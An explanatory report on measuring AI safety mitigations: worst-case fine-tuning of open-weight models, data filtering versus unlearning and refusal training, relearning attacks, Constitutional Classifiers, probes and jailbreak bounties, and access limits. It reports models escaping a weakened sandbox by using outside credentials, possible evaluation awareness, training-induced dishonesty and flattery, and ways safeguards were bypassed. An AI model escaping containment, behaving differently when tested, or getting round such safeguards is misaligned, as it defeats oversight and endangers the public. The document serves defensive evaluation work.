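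The compliance figures are also quite uncertain because each model was given only 39 requests. Five harmful answers out of 39 is a rate of 13%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 27%. The difference between GPT-4o and the others is too large to be due to chance, but the evidence that the other three were below the 20% limit is weaker. The case study doesn't measure the effect of any company's mitigations, because nobody put the 39 requests to versions of these four models without the mitigations. The experiment with the Llama models comes closer to measuring that effect.

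Bowen and colleagues also surveyed what companies had disclosed about models from around 2024. OpenAI reported results for o1 both with and without mitigations. Anthropic reported dangerous-capability results only for "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, and didn't say how often those versions refused. Google reported results only for Gemini 1.5 with mitigations, and said that refusals had become more frequent but gave no rate. Meta published one sentence about weapons risks from Llama 3.1, which didn't make clear which version it referred to. Alibaba published a brief test of how Qwen-2 handled harmful requests, and DeepSeek published no safety evaluation of DeepSeek-V3. Outside evaluators, including METR and the British government's institute, mostly tested models with mitigations.

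Based on the survey, Bowen and colleagues recommended that government safety agencies get access to pre-mitigation models, and that the law require companies to disclose test results from before and after mitigation. They noted that the second draft of the EU's code of practice for AI developers already called for a comparison of risk with and without mitigations.

Bowen and colleagues argue that evaluations should test both what a model can do without its safeguards and how reliably it refuses with them, because evaluations should help companies and governments plan as well as establish whether a model is safe. Testing refusals on a harmless model shows whether the same safeguards are likely to work on a dangerous successor, and testing the capability of a model that refuses shows how bad things could get if its safeguards fail. This is their reply to the objection that a company needs only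 one convincing argument for safety, either that the unprotected model can't do anything dangerous or that the protected one reliably refuses.

The reply doesn't really answer the objection for a single release. A company that has thoroughly shown its model to be harmless can probably release it without measuring how often it refuses. But the objection is much weaker when the company relies on refusals, because its safety argument then assumes that no one will get around them, and the harm if someone does depends on what the model can do without them. The objection also doesn't help a company that claims its mitigations reduced the risk, because showing a reduction requires evidence of the risk both with and without them.

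Building an unprotected model is itself risky because someone could steal it. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge this but think strict security can manage the risk. They also limit their proposal to misuse. If a model might deceive its evaluators, comparing what it can do with what it refuses to do may reveal little about the risk it poses.

### OpenAI's worst case for gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of two models called gpt-oss. It had trained them to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who downloaded the weights could undo that training. A test of the released version would therefore have measured a protection that a determined attacker would remove. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues instead tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

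OpenAI researchers imagined an attacker with expertise in AI and a computing budget of several million dollars, but no ability to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They tested gpt-oss before and after fine-tuning it to be more capable in biology and cybersecurity, and compared it with OpenAI's o3, whose weights are private. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level of danger in both subjects. For biology, the researchers used a helpful-only version of o3. They also tested open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba to see how much gpt-oss would add to what was already available.

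The largest changes were in biology. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the nearly finished gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, so the score was almost no evidence of what it knew. The altered model scored above the human expert baseline on the same questions, but did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It also did worse than o3 on all of OpenAI's own biology tests except one, where it scored one point higher. On tests by SecureBio, an outside organisation, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with web browsing.

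In cybersecurity, the changes made little difference. The original gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and further training produced only a small improvement that could have been due to chance. Every version scored below o3 on the hacking challenges. All the models, including o3, failed every longer attack on a simulated network unless they received hints.

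OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the altered model did not reach the High level. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release would add at most slightly to the biological capabilities of openly available models. OpenAI then published the weights.

The study supports a claim about how dangerous the model could become, and it doesn't count refusal training as a safeguard. That was appropriate because OpenAI couldn't take back the weights after releasing them. But the conclusion is only as strong as the attempt to make the model dangerous. Wallace and colleagues note that they used fairly little training material and simple tools, and didn't add back the documents OpenAI had filtered out. A real attacker might do better on all three. The comparison with other open models is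 biased in the opposite direction, because the researchers altered gpt-oss and left the others as they were. The others would probably have scored as more dangerous if they had been altered too, so gpt-oss may have added even less risk than it seemed to.

Wallace and colleagues also tried to measure the effect of data filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of material from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, but not when it trained o4-mini, which had similar general abilities. After the researchers trained both models not to refuse, they also performed similarly in biology, which suggests that the filtering had little effect. This evidence is limited because o4-mini is a different model, not gpt-oss without the filtering. If gpt-oss would otherwise have been better at biology for an unrelated reason, the filtering could have worked and the scores would still match.

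### When a newer version scores better

People are even more tempted to compare different models when one replaces the other. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to contain a model's actions. The models could solve most of the tasks only by escaping. The figures show how often each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

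| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |

The fall from 39% to 3.1% is a large improvement in the model's behaviour on this test, but it doesn't show that any one safety measure was responsible. Anthropic may have changed the training data, the rewards and much else between the two versions. The underlying model may have changed too. thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes Mythos 5.2 as a variant of an internal system known as Model 3, and readers can't tell from a version number which earlier releases came from the same system. Part of the fall could also come from the model recognising the test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, argues that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how such recognition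 changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour.

Suppose Anthropic introduced one new safety measure in Mythos 5.2. The measure's effect is the difference between Mythos 5.2's scores with and without it. The rest of the 35.9-point fall from Mythos 5 comes from other changes between the models. The published figures fit a wide range of effects equally well. If Mythos 5.2 would have scored 30% without the measure, the measure removed 26.9 points, but if it would have scored 5%, the measure removed only 1.9 points.

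Safeguards can also mask a decline in the underlying model from one version to the next. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 less robust than Opus 4.7 in several settings against prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material an AI agent reads during a task. Additional safeguards brought the new model's overall protection roughly back to the old model's level.

In the Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic explains that it had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents. It found that this training had contributed to dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour, so it left the training out of Opus 4.8. In a simulated retail business, Opus 4.8 no longer showed the same misbehaviour, but it fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals than Opus 4.7.

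Removing the training may also have made Opus 4.8 more vulnerable to prompt injection, since resisting a scammer and resisting hidden instructions both require a model to distrust what it reads. But Anthropic describes the removal when it explains the retail results, and Opus 4.8 differs from Opus 4.7 in many other ways. Comparing the two versions can't rule out those other differences as causes of the prompt injection results.

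### Changing one thing at a time

To measure a mitigation's effect, evaluators need two versions of a model with the same base model and training recipe, differing only in the mitigation. They also need to run the same tests on both, with the same tools and elicitation effort. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic could restore the removed training without changing the rest of the recipe. If robustness to prompt injection then returned to the level of Opus 4.7, the removal would be the likely cause of the drop. To test a new safety measure in Mythos 5.2, the company would need a second Mythos 5.2 made the same way but without that measure.

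It is easiest to find out what a model would do without a mitigation when the mitigation doesn't change the model's weights. In the Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic reports results for conversations about disordered eating both without a system prompt and in its chat product, which has one. The model gave harmful responses to about 2% of potentially risky requests without the system prompt and 0.2% in the chat product. The previous model improved by a similar amount in the chat product, which makes it more likely that the product's instructions caused the difference, rather than chance.

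Such a comparison can also show that a mitigation has no measurable benefit. Anthropic used to add a reminder to the files its coding agent read, telling the model to consider whether their contents were malicious. The company removed the reminder after finding that it no longer measurably improved security.

Filters around a model are almost as easy to study. Fable and Mythos share the same weights, so evaluators can send both the same dangerous requests and attribute most of the difference in their responses to their safeguards. Comparing how customers use the two products wouldn't isolate the safeguards' effect, because the customers differ too. Comparing responses to the same requests also can't explain the improvement in the sandbox tests if it came from training, which affects both products alike.

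The effect of a mitigation that changes the weights is more expensive to isolate. A developer can save a copy of the model before adding the mitigation, then continue training two copies, one with it and one without. The copy without it should get a similar amount of neutral training instead, or the difference between the two may only reflect more training. Repeating the comparison several times would show how much two runs differ by chance. This is affordable for a mitigation added near the end of training, but one that begins with the pretraining data could require training a very expensive model twice, so developers will often have to experiment on a smaller model and hope that the result carries over.

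The measured effect of a mitigation depends on which other protections are in place, even in a perfectly controlled comparison. Suppose an unprotected model gives dangerous help in 60% of attempts. Refusal training alone reduces this to 15%, a filter alone reduces it to 12%, and the two together reduce it to 5%. The filter therefore removes 48 percentage points if it is the only protection, but 10 if the model already has refusal training. The 10-point reduction is the relevant figure for a company deciding whether to keep the filter. The 48-point reduction is a better guide to how much the filter would help after an attacker has defeated the refusal training, though it is probably optimistic, because that attacker may also be good at defeating the filter.

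## Removing a capability and training a model to refuse

Suppose a user asks two chatbots how to grow a dangerous virus, and neither gives useful instructions. One never learned how, while the other learned how and was then trained to refuse. Both score zero on a test that counts harmful answers. But if someone gets past the refusals, only the chatbot that learned how can give the instructions.

Developers have four main ways of changing a model's weights to keep it from giving dangerous help. They can filter the training data, make a finished model unlearn a subject, confine knowledge of the subject to one part of the model and delete that part, or train the model to refuse.

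### What each method does to the model

Data filtering keeps material about a dangerous subject out of pretraining. If the filter works, the weights contain little about it beyond what the model can piece together from related subjects, and users get poor answers instead of refusals. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. One of their models described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

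Developers also use "filtering" for measures that have little to do with weapons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists filtering among the safety work on the language model Beam, but the filters it describes dealt with duplicates, personal information and content such as pornography. Beam's developers left filters for particular harms to future versions. A company's statement that it filtered its data is therefore weak evidence that its model lacks dangerous knowledge, unless the company specifies what it removed.

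In unlearning, the developer trains a finished model a little further so that text on the dangerous subject, but not other text, disrupts the model's internal processing. A common method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), steers the model's internal representation of dangerous text towards a random pattern. Another, circuit breaking, pushes that representation away from its original form. Users then get wrong answers on that subject, but the weights may still hold most of the knowledge.

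Knowledge localisation takes place during pretraining, and the developer keeps the dangerous documents in the training data. *Gradient Routing* (2024) set out the basic approach, which reserves a small part of the network for the dangerous subject and steers what the model learns about it into that part. After training, the developer deletes the part by setting its weights to zero. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues developed a stricter version, selective gradient masking, through an Anthropic research programme. Documents labelled as dangerous can change only the reserved part. The researchers also switch that part off while the model trains on text known to be harmless, so the rest of the network learns to work without it.

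Localisation is attractive because it tolerates labelling mistakes. Once labelled documents have made the reserved part of the model specialise in a subject, training on unlabelled documents about that subject mostly changes the same part. Shilov and colleagues tested this by removing Spanish from a small model trained on English and Spanish stories. They left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens (word fragments). After they deleted the reserved part, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on fewer than one million tokens of it.

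Refusal training leaves the knowledge in place and changes what the model does when someone asks for it. In supervised training, the model learns to imitate refusals that developers have paired with dangerous requests. With human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning rewards answers that model scores highly. With written principles, an AI model can do much of the judging by checking answers against a document such as Anthropic's constitution. Developers often combine these methods. Beam's developers trained a separate copy of the model on its principles, using both examples and reinforcement learning, and then merged what it had learned with the abilities of another copy.

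A model trained to refuse does so explicitly, which is at least more honest than giving a confident falsehood, but its underlying abilities may not have changed much. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier study that describes the effect of such further training as a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has.

A developer can also train a filtered model to refuse, although this might not work because the model has to recognise a subject it never studied. Rathi and Radford tried it with medical questions. A model trained without individual medical words and phrases refused these questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, and it still answered ordinary requests. But a model trained without whole medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The researchers suspect that a filtered model learns to separate familiar from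 unfamiliar text. That would also explain why their filtered models were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another. This weakness would make it hard to train them to refuse questions about one dangerous subject and answer questions about a similar one.

### Telling a missing ability from a hidden one

The simplest test, which Bowen and colleagues also used, is to ask multiple-choice questions that a model has no reason to refuse. A low score is harder to interpret than a high one, because filtering and unlearning both produce low scores. The questions can also be too easy to guess. On WMDP-Bio, a standard set of four-choice questions on weapons-relevant biology, O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. They removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a harder format in which the model never sees the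 choices side by side.

Evaluators can also put the missing facts in the prompt. A model that lacks only the facts should then do well, because it can still read and reason. If a model still fails, its training is probably disrupting how it handles the subject. A model that never learned the dangerous facts may therefore make the best use of them when someone supplies them.

The third test measures how much retraining it takes to bring the ability back. Uncovering hidden knowledge should take much less relevant text than learning a subject from nothing. Retraining on unrelated text gives especially strong evidence. If a model regains its knowledge of virology after training on an encyclopedia article about a football club, the knowledge must still have been in the model, because the article couldn't have taught it. Evaluators can get similar evidence by retraining a model on some facts about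 a subject and testing it on others.

A model whose accuracy rises from 25% to 45% after retraining has recovered more than one that rises from 40% to 50%, but its final accuracy is lower. This can make results hard to compare, so *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses models that had almost the same accuracy before retraining, and measures their accuracy afterwards on questions left out of the retraining.

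### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the AI Security Institute and Oxford used all three tests. They trained several models from scratch, varying how much weapons-related biology they filtered out of the training text. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (weights) and was trained on 550 billion tokens.

The full filter first searched each document for terms from a keyword list, then used a small classifier to review documents that contained at least two. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search flagged, about 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase.

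On the harder question format, the filtered models did no better than chance. On ordinary multiple-choice questions they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, though circuit breaking lowered scores further. The researchers found no overall loss in general knowledge, reading or common-sense reasoning.

They then retrained the models for 10,000 steps (weight updates) on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the removed subjects. The filtered models were still substantially resistant to relearning at the end, having lasted more than ten times as long as earlier methods applied after pretraining. The contrast was even clearer when they retrained the models on unrelated Wikipedia text, which quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. This is good evidence that circuit breaking had hidden the knowledge and filtering had kept most of it out.

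The filtered models could still use dangerous information when a user supplied it. The researchers tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. Models with circuit breaking resisted even with the abstract, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination of methods withstood retraining together with supplied information. The researchers also tried adding false biology to the training data, hoping to make the models harder to retrain, but this often raised the models' scores instead.

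These models were fairly weak even for their size and had no chat training. O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' factual knowledge but did not test whether anyone could use them to do something dangerous. They also acknowledge that other attacks would probably recover more than theirs did.

### Later evidence

Several studies have since found that filtering lasts longer than unlearning, although the largest new model in these studies had 5 billion parameters, fewer than the Deep Ignorance models. Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring the unfiltered model's performance on biology text took 13 million tokens of retraining after RMU, 85 to 92 million after filtering, and 92 million after selective gradient masking.

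Filtering also seems to work better on larger models. When Rathi and Radford filtered out individual words and phrases, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, had the medical skill of an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. Both effects grew with model size. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models of up to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, the gap between filtered and unfiltered ones widened on the removed subjects and stayed small on the rest. In a separate test on a model with 800 million parameters, modest retraining reversed most of the effect of an unlearning method.

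OpenAI's filtering, however, appeared to have little effect on gpt-oss, a much larger model than any of these. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) suggest that the filter's details matter a great deal, and note that developers rarely publish them.

Filtering also works less well on behaviour than on knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it seems more effective for broad subjects than for narrow behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because technical facts are precise and come from a small share of documents, while a model can be abusive, or willing to help with a crime, without specialised knowledge. Removing toxic text can even make later safety training less robust, perhaps because the model has seen too few examples of what it should avoid.

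The amount of retraining needed to undo filtering varies widely between studies. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents from the training data of a model with about a billion parameters. After retraining on 100,000 tokens of medical papers, the model predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model did. Shilov and colleagues used more than twice that many tokens in a single retraining step. Part of the gap is probably because Glarou and Jaggi chose the retraining settings that worked fastest against each model, but the subjects, training data and models also differed. A figure such as "300 million tokens" therefore describes one attack on one model, and is weak evidence of how much retraining filtering can withstand in general.

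Glarou and Jaggi's own method was harder to undo. At regular intervals during pretraining, they trained the model to get worse at predicting some of the documents they had removed. Undoing this took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as undoing filtering alone. Filtering the data and then applying RMU after pretraining took only 0.15 million tokens to undo.

The most serious challenge to Deep Ignorance comes from a new test of the same models. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) rewrote the models' weights in a mathematically equivalent form. The rewriting takes little compute, adds no knowledge and leaves a model's answers unchanged, but it affects how quickly the model learns. They then retrained each version for 293 steps and averaged the results over three runs.

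| Model | Accuracy on the questions used in retraining | Accuracy on questions held back |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original form | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, original form | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The filtered model looks well protected in its original form, but rewriting it closes the gap on the questions used in retraining and more than half of the gap on the held-back questions. The unfiltered model's result is more worrying for anyone who relies on this kind of test. That model was trained on all the dangerous text, yet its rewritten version scored slightly lower on the held-back questions than the original filtered model, so a developer could apparently make a model look resistant without removing anything from it.

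Rosati and colleagues argue that the apparent resistance in Deep Ignorance came from the form of the weights. That may be too strong, since 293 steps is under 3% of the length of the original attack, and three runs are too few to rule out chance. The finding also doesn't explain why unrelated text undid circuit breaking but not filtering. Rosati and colleagues accept that filtering can still be useful. Their main conclusion is that removing information cannot by itself guarantee slow relearning, and their experiment supports it well.

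### Open weights and access through a server

Publishing a model's weights changes which of these mitigations matter, because users can then retrain the model and the developer can't recall it. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. When the company found that an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, it restored the previous version. It couldn't have done that for every copy of gpt-oss, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

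For an open release, refusal training and unlearning are useful mainly against people who don't try to remove them. Safety training and unlearning have often failed within dozens of retraining steps, and Casper and colleagues estimate that the best methods have withstood several hundred steps when outsiders attacked them. Thousands of open models with their safeguards disabled are already in circulation.

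Filtering training data has a better claim to count as removing a capability, but how much protection it gives depends on what an attacker lacks. The 10,000-step attack in Deep Ignorance took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, so a lack of computing power would stop very few people. Suitable text may be harder to get. The WMDP questions and documents, which are fairly harmless, cost over $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues think collecting good material for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. Nobody has established how much material an attacker would need.

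The evidence therefore supports the claim that filtering makes a particular kind of retraining slower or more expensive, but not the claim that the model can never become dangerous. A University of Oxford news item quotes one of the study's authors saying the resulting model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. The paper's wording is more cautious, and results published since then make the stronger claim hard to defend.

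Someone who downloads a filtered model can also connect it to a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the same person could use the search engine directly, so the model may add little. This argument is reasonable for a fact that appears in a single paper, but less so for a task that requires finding and combining many facts. Human experts search their own subject better than beginners do, but Casper and colleagues know of no test of whether large models also search a subject better when they know more about it.

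Refusal training and unlearning are more useful when users can reach the model only through the company's servers. Users then can't retrain the model unless the company sells that as a service, and staff can look for attacks and update the model. EleutherAI's web summary of *Deep Ignorance* says that suppressing knowledge could plausibly work, but only in this setting. Filtering the training data gives such a company further protection, because a jailbreak can't extract knowledge that the model doesn't have. It also limits the damage if someone steals the weights. The benefit shrinks if the product can search the web, so the company also has to control what the search tool returns.

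Localisation could let a company serve different users from one training run. Roland and colleagues gave a model removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a programming language. A company could offer 16 combinations of these modules, including a version with all four removed that might be suitable for open release. By contrast, Fable still has the ability that Anthropic's filters block. Anthropic says it hasn't used the modular method in any Claude model or tested it at the scale of its leading models.

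### What the removed knowledge was good for

Filters remove a good deal of harmless text. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier from the Deep Ignorance study that catches 98% of hazardous biology documents, but 56% of the documents it flags are harmless. A looser setting would keep more useful science but also let more hazardous documents through. When Roland and colleagues left half of the training data unlabelled, filtering became much less effective. The filtered model predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 85% of its training, compared with 60% for the modular method.

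Removing a capability does the most damage to closely related subjects. Rathi and Radford's models lost a little knowledge of biology along with medicine, although removing words and phrases did less harm than removing enough whole documents to suppress medicine equally well. Shilov and colleagues found that a strict filter, which also removed text on medicine, chemistry and environmental science, reduced biology knowledge further but damaged those subjects too. Selective gradient masking gave a better trade-off, but needed about 5% more computing power to reach the same general ability.

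Most of these experiments measure lost usefulness by testing models on general exams or on how well they predict text. Deep Ignorance, for example, used high-school and college biology questions, which a model could pass and still be much less useful to a virologist designing a vaccine. Understanding a software flaw helps people both repair it and exploit it. Anthropic says that some knowledge of this kind may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate the two cleanly.

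Refusal training keeps the knowledge in the model, and a developer can relax it for vetted researchers or correct it in the next update. A mistake in filtering the training data is much harder to fix. Casper and colleagues point out that the developer may not notice it until the end of a long training run, and might then have to retrain the model from scratch.

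## Filters and access limits around the model

A developer that runs the model on its own servers can also, without changing the model's weights, control what goes in, what comes out and who may use it. The developer can replace a filter or close an account without retraining the model.

### How a filter decides

A filter scores how likely a piece of text is to be harmful and blocks the text if the score passes a threshold. An input filter reads the user's request, and an output filter reads the model's answer. Training a model specifically to filter text takes longer than asking an ordinary language model to judge it, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that a specially trained model can make checking large volumes of text cheaper and faster.

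Every filter sometimes blocks something harmless (a false positive) and sometimes lets something harmful through (a false negative). Lowering the threshold for blocking reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

Because real attacks are rare, even a filter with a tiny false positive rate can block mostly harmless requests. Suppose a company receives a million requests a day, ten of them from people trying to build a weapon, and its filter catches 95% of attacks and wrongly blocks 0.1% of everything else. It would block nine or ten attacks and about 1,000 harmless requests a day, so about 99% of the requests it blocks would be harmless.

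Google DeepMind weighed false alarms against missed attacks when it chose a filter threshold for its Gemini models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error on a set of test requests about cyberattacks. A false alarm on an ordinary request counted ten times as much as a missed attack, and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless question about security. These weights reflect a judgement about how much each kind of error matters, so a company with different priorities would get a different threshold from the same filter.

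The false positive rate also depends on what users ask about. When Kramár and colleagues used the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash as a filter, it wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding requests but 14% of harmless cybersecurity questions. A company could truthfully advertise the first figure even if security professionals found the product frustrating to use.

Anthropic sets its filter thresholds to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, which *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a "safety margin". The margin was especially wide for biology. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, the filter blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a weaker model. In August, Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules and retrained it, which cut these diversions by about 85%, according to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

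False positives can fall because the filter became more accurate, because the company raised the threshold and accepted more misses, or because the company changed what it wants to block. To tell the first two apart, readers also need the miss rate before and after the change. When Anthropic reported 60% fewer false positives from its cybersecurity filters in September, it explained that part of the fall came from allowing Fable 5.1 to look for software flaws. That part reflects a new policy and isn't evidence that the filter became more accurate.

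Chatbots display their answers while still producing them, so an output filter has to predict from the beginning of an answer whether the whole will be harmful. The filter updates a harm score with each new token, and the system cuts the answer off when the score passes a threshold. If the filter recognises harm late, the user may already have read most of the answer.

### Constitutional Classifiers

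Anthropic ran the first detailed public test of such a system. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, which they called a constitution (separate from the document of values that Anthropic uses to train Claude). They had a helpful-only model generate examples of each kind, then used these to train an input filter and an output filter. When a new threat appears, the company can edit the list and generate new examples.

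The researchers tested two versions of the filter, whose results are easy to confuse. The first was a prototype protecting Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers invited 405 people to attack it, of whom about 183 took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that would get answers to all ten prohibited questions about weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a helpful-only model would give. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none of their 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was too much for a commercial product.

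The second version used filters that needed less computing, more examples of harmless content and new thresholds, and covered chemical weapons. The researchers tested it with thousands of automatically generated jailbreak attempts instead of recruiting people. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary of the work, reports that 86% of attempts succeeded without the filters and 4.4% with them. The filters raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing required by 23.7%.

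The fall from 86% to 4.4% measures the filters' effect fairly well, since both tests used the same model with its refusal training intact. But both figures depend on the choice of attacks. Sharma and colleagues discarded any prompt that failed against a helpful-only model, so 86% is the success rate of attacks already known to work on a model that doesn't refuse, not an estimate of how often an ordinary malicious request would succeed.

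Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which was too few to be statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable on questions about chemistry.

In February 2025, Anthropic then opened a filtered model to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got past at least one question spent roughly 3,700 hours on the challenge. Four got past all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The test was easier for attackers than real life because an automatic grader told them when an answer was good enough and Anthropic didn't update the filters during the week. Still, the public contest produced a universal jailbreak within days, after two months of the earlier programme had produced none. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later attributed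 this jailbreak to the earlier programme, although the original paper reports none from that programme.

The earlier programme found a different sort of weakness. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers found that a programming error had let up to 128 more tokens through after the output filter flagged the answer. Because the fault was in the software around the filter, testing the filter separately from the product would have missed it.

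### Classifiers that read the model's activations

Probes read a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. Because the model already computes these numbers, running a probe adds almost no computation.

Probes share features with both model-level and system-level mitigations. Adding a probe doesn't change the model's weights, and the company can switch it off like any other filter. But a probe depends on the internal workings of one model, whereas a text filter can often work with several models.

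Kramár and colleagues found that their best probes were about as accurate as a language model used as a filter, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. An earlier, simpler probe trained on short requests missed 99% of attacks that came with a very long document, because averaging over the whole text drowned out the harmful part. The researchers' preferred design takes the highest score from any short stretch of text, and it missed only 3% of these attacks without any training on long ones. However, it missed 42% of requests that another AI model had disguised. Google has put probes of this kind into use, but the researchers acknowledge that their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

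Anthropic made a probe central to its next system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses a flaw in the 2025 design, whose input and output filters each checked only half of the conversation. An answer can look harmless unless it is read alongside the question. The researchers replaced the two filters with one that reads the whole exchange, but this took 50% more compute. To reduce this, they had a lightweight filter screen every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a stronger filter. In the final version, the first filter is a probe. It passes on about 5.5% of traffic, and the system classifies those exchanges by combining the probe's score with the stronger filter's.

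The researchers paid people to attack each version with eight questions about weapons. They counted an attack as high-risk if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the questions.

| System | Computing cost compared with the older design | High-risk attacks found per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 1.9 | 0.073% |
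| One filter that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter, then a stronger one | 27.8% | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then the probe and a filter together | 3.5% | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The lower running cost is the best-supported result. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running a large Claude model, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 filters.

The gain in robustness is less certain. The rates in the table come from 13 high-risk attacks on the oldest design and one on the newest, which faced far fewer attempts. If the two systems were equally robust and each attempt were independent, the newest would still do at least this well about 15% of the time. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the researchers changed the questions and payments partway through the series.

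Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. Nobody in the programme found one for the version with two text filters either, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside it did find universal jailbreaks for that version, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% comes from the 2025 study. The researchers' own updated copy of the older design refused 0.073% of real traffic, and against that figure the drop is about a third.

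### Limits on who can use the model

A filter that reads only the question cannot tell a vaccine researcher from a would-be poisoner who asks the same thing. Access limits deal with this by checking who is asking.

The most basic limit is an identity check, and several others depend on it. Identity checks are hard to do well, as became clear in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from foreign nationals. According to Anthropic, it had no reliable way to check nationality as people logged in, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored general access to Fable on 1 July, after the government lifted the order.

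Tiered access gives vetted users fewer restrictions, and developers can lift restrictions in one subject while keeping them in others. Anthropic planned to let selected biologists use Fable 5 without its biology filters but with its cybersecurity filters still on. This limits the damage from a vetting mistake, since a wrongly approved user would get no extra help with hacking. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers also require vetted users to follow good security practices, because an attacker may find it easier to steal an approved account than to pass the vetting.

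Anthropic also used a staged release, giving an earlier model of the same class to a limited group of cyber defenders in April 2026 before releasing Fable 5 to the public in June with new filters. A small first stage is good for finding accidents and bugs, but it is a poor test of safeguards against misuse because vetted defenders have little reason to attack them. Three days after Fable 5's public release, the government issued its order in response to a report that Amazon researchers had got around some of the model's cybersecurity safeguards. The first stage hadn't prepared anyone for the report, though Anthropic found that much weaker models could do what the researchers had got Fable 5 to do.

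Account bans stop a user only after an attempt at misuse, so they work best against people who need many attempts or a long series of answers. They achieve little if the user can quickly open another account. Many flagged users are harmless, which makes a single flag poor grounds for a ban, so companies look for repeated flags or a suspicious pattern across requests. To do this, they need to keep records. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. It later let some business customers use Fable 5.1 with nothing retained while it built a system that stores the records with the customer. Until that system is ready, Anthropic presumably can't review those customers' past requests.

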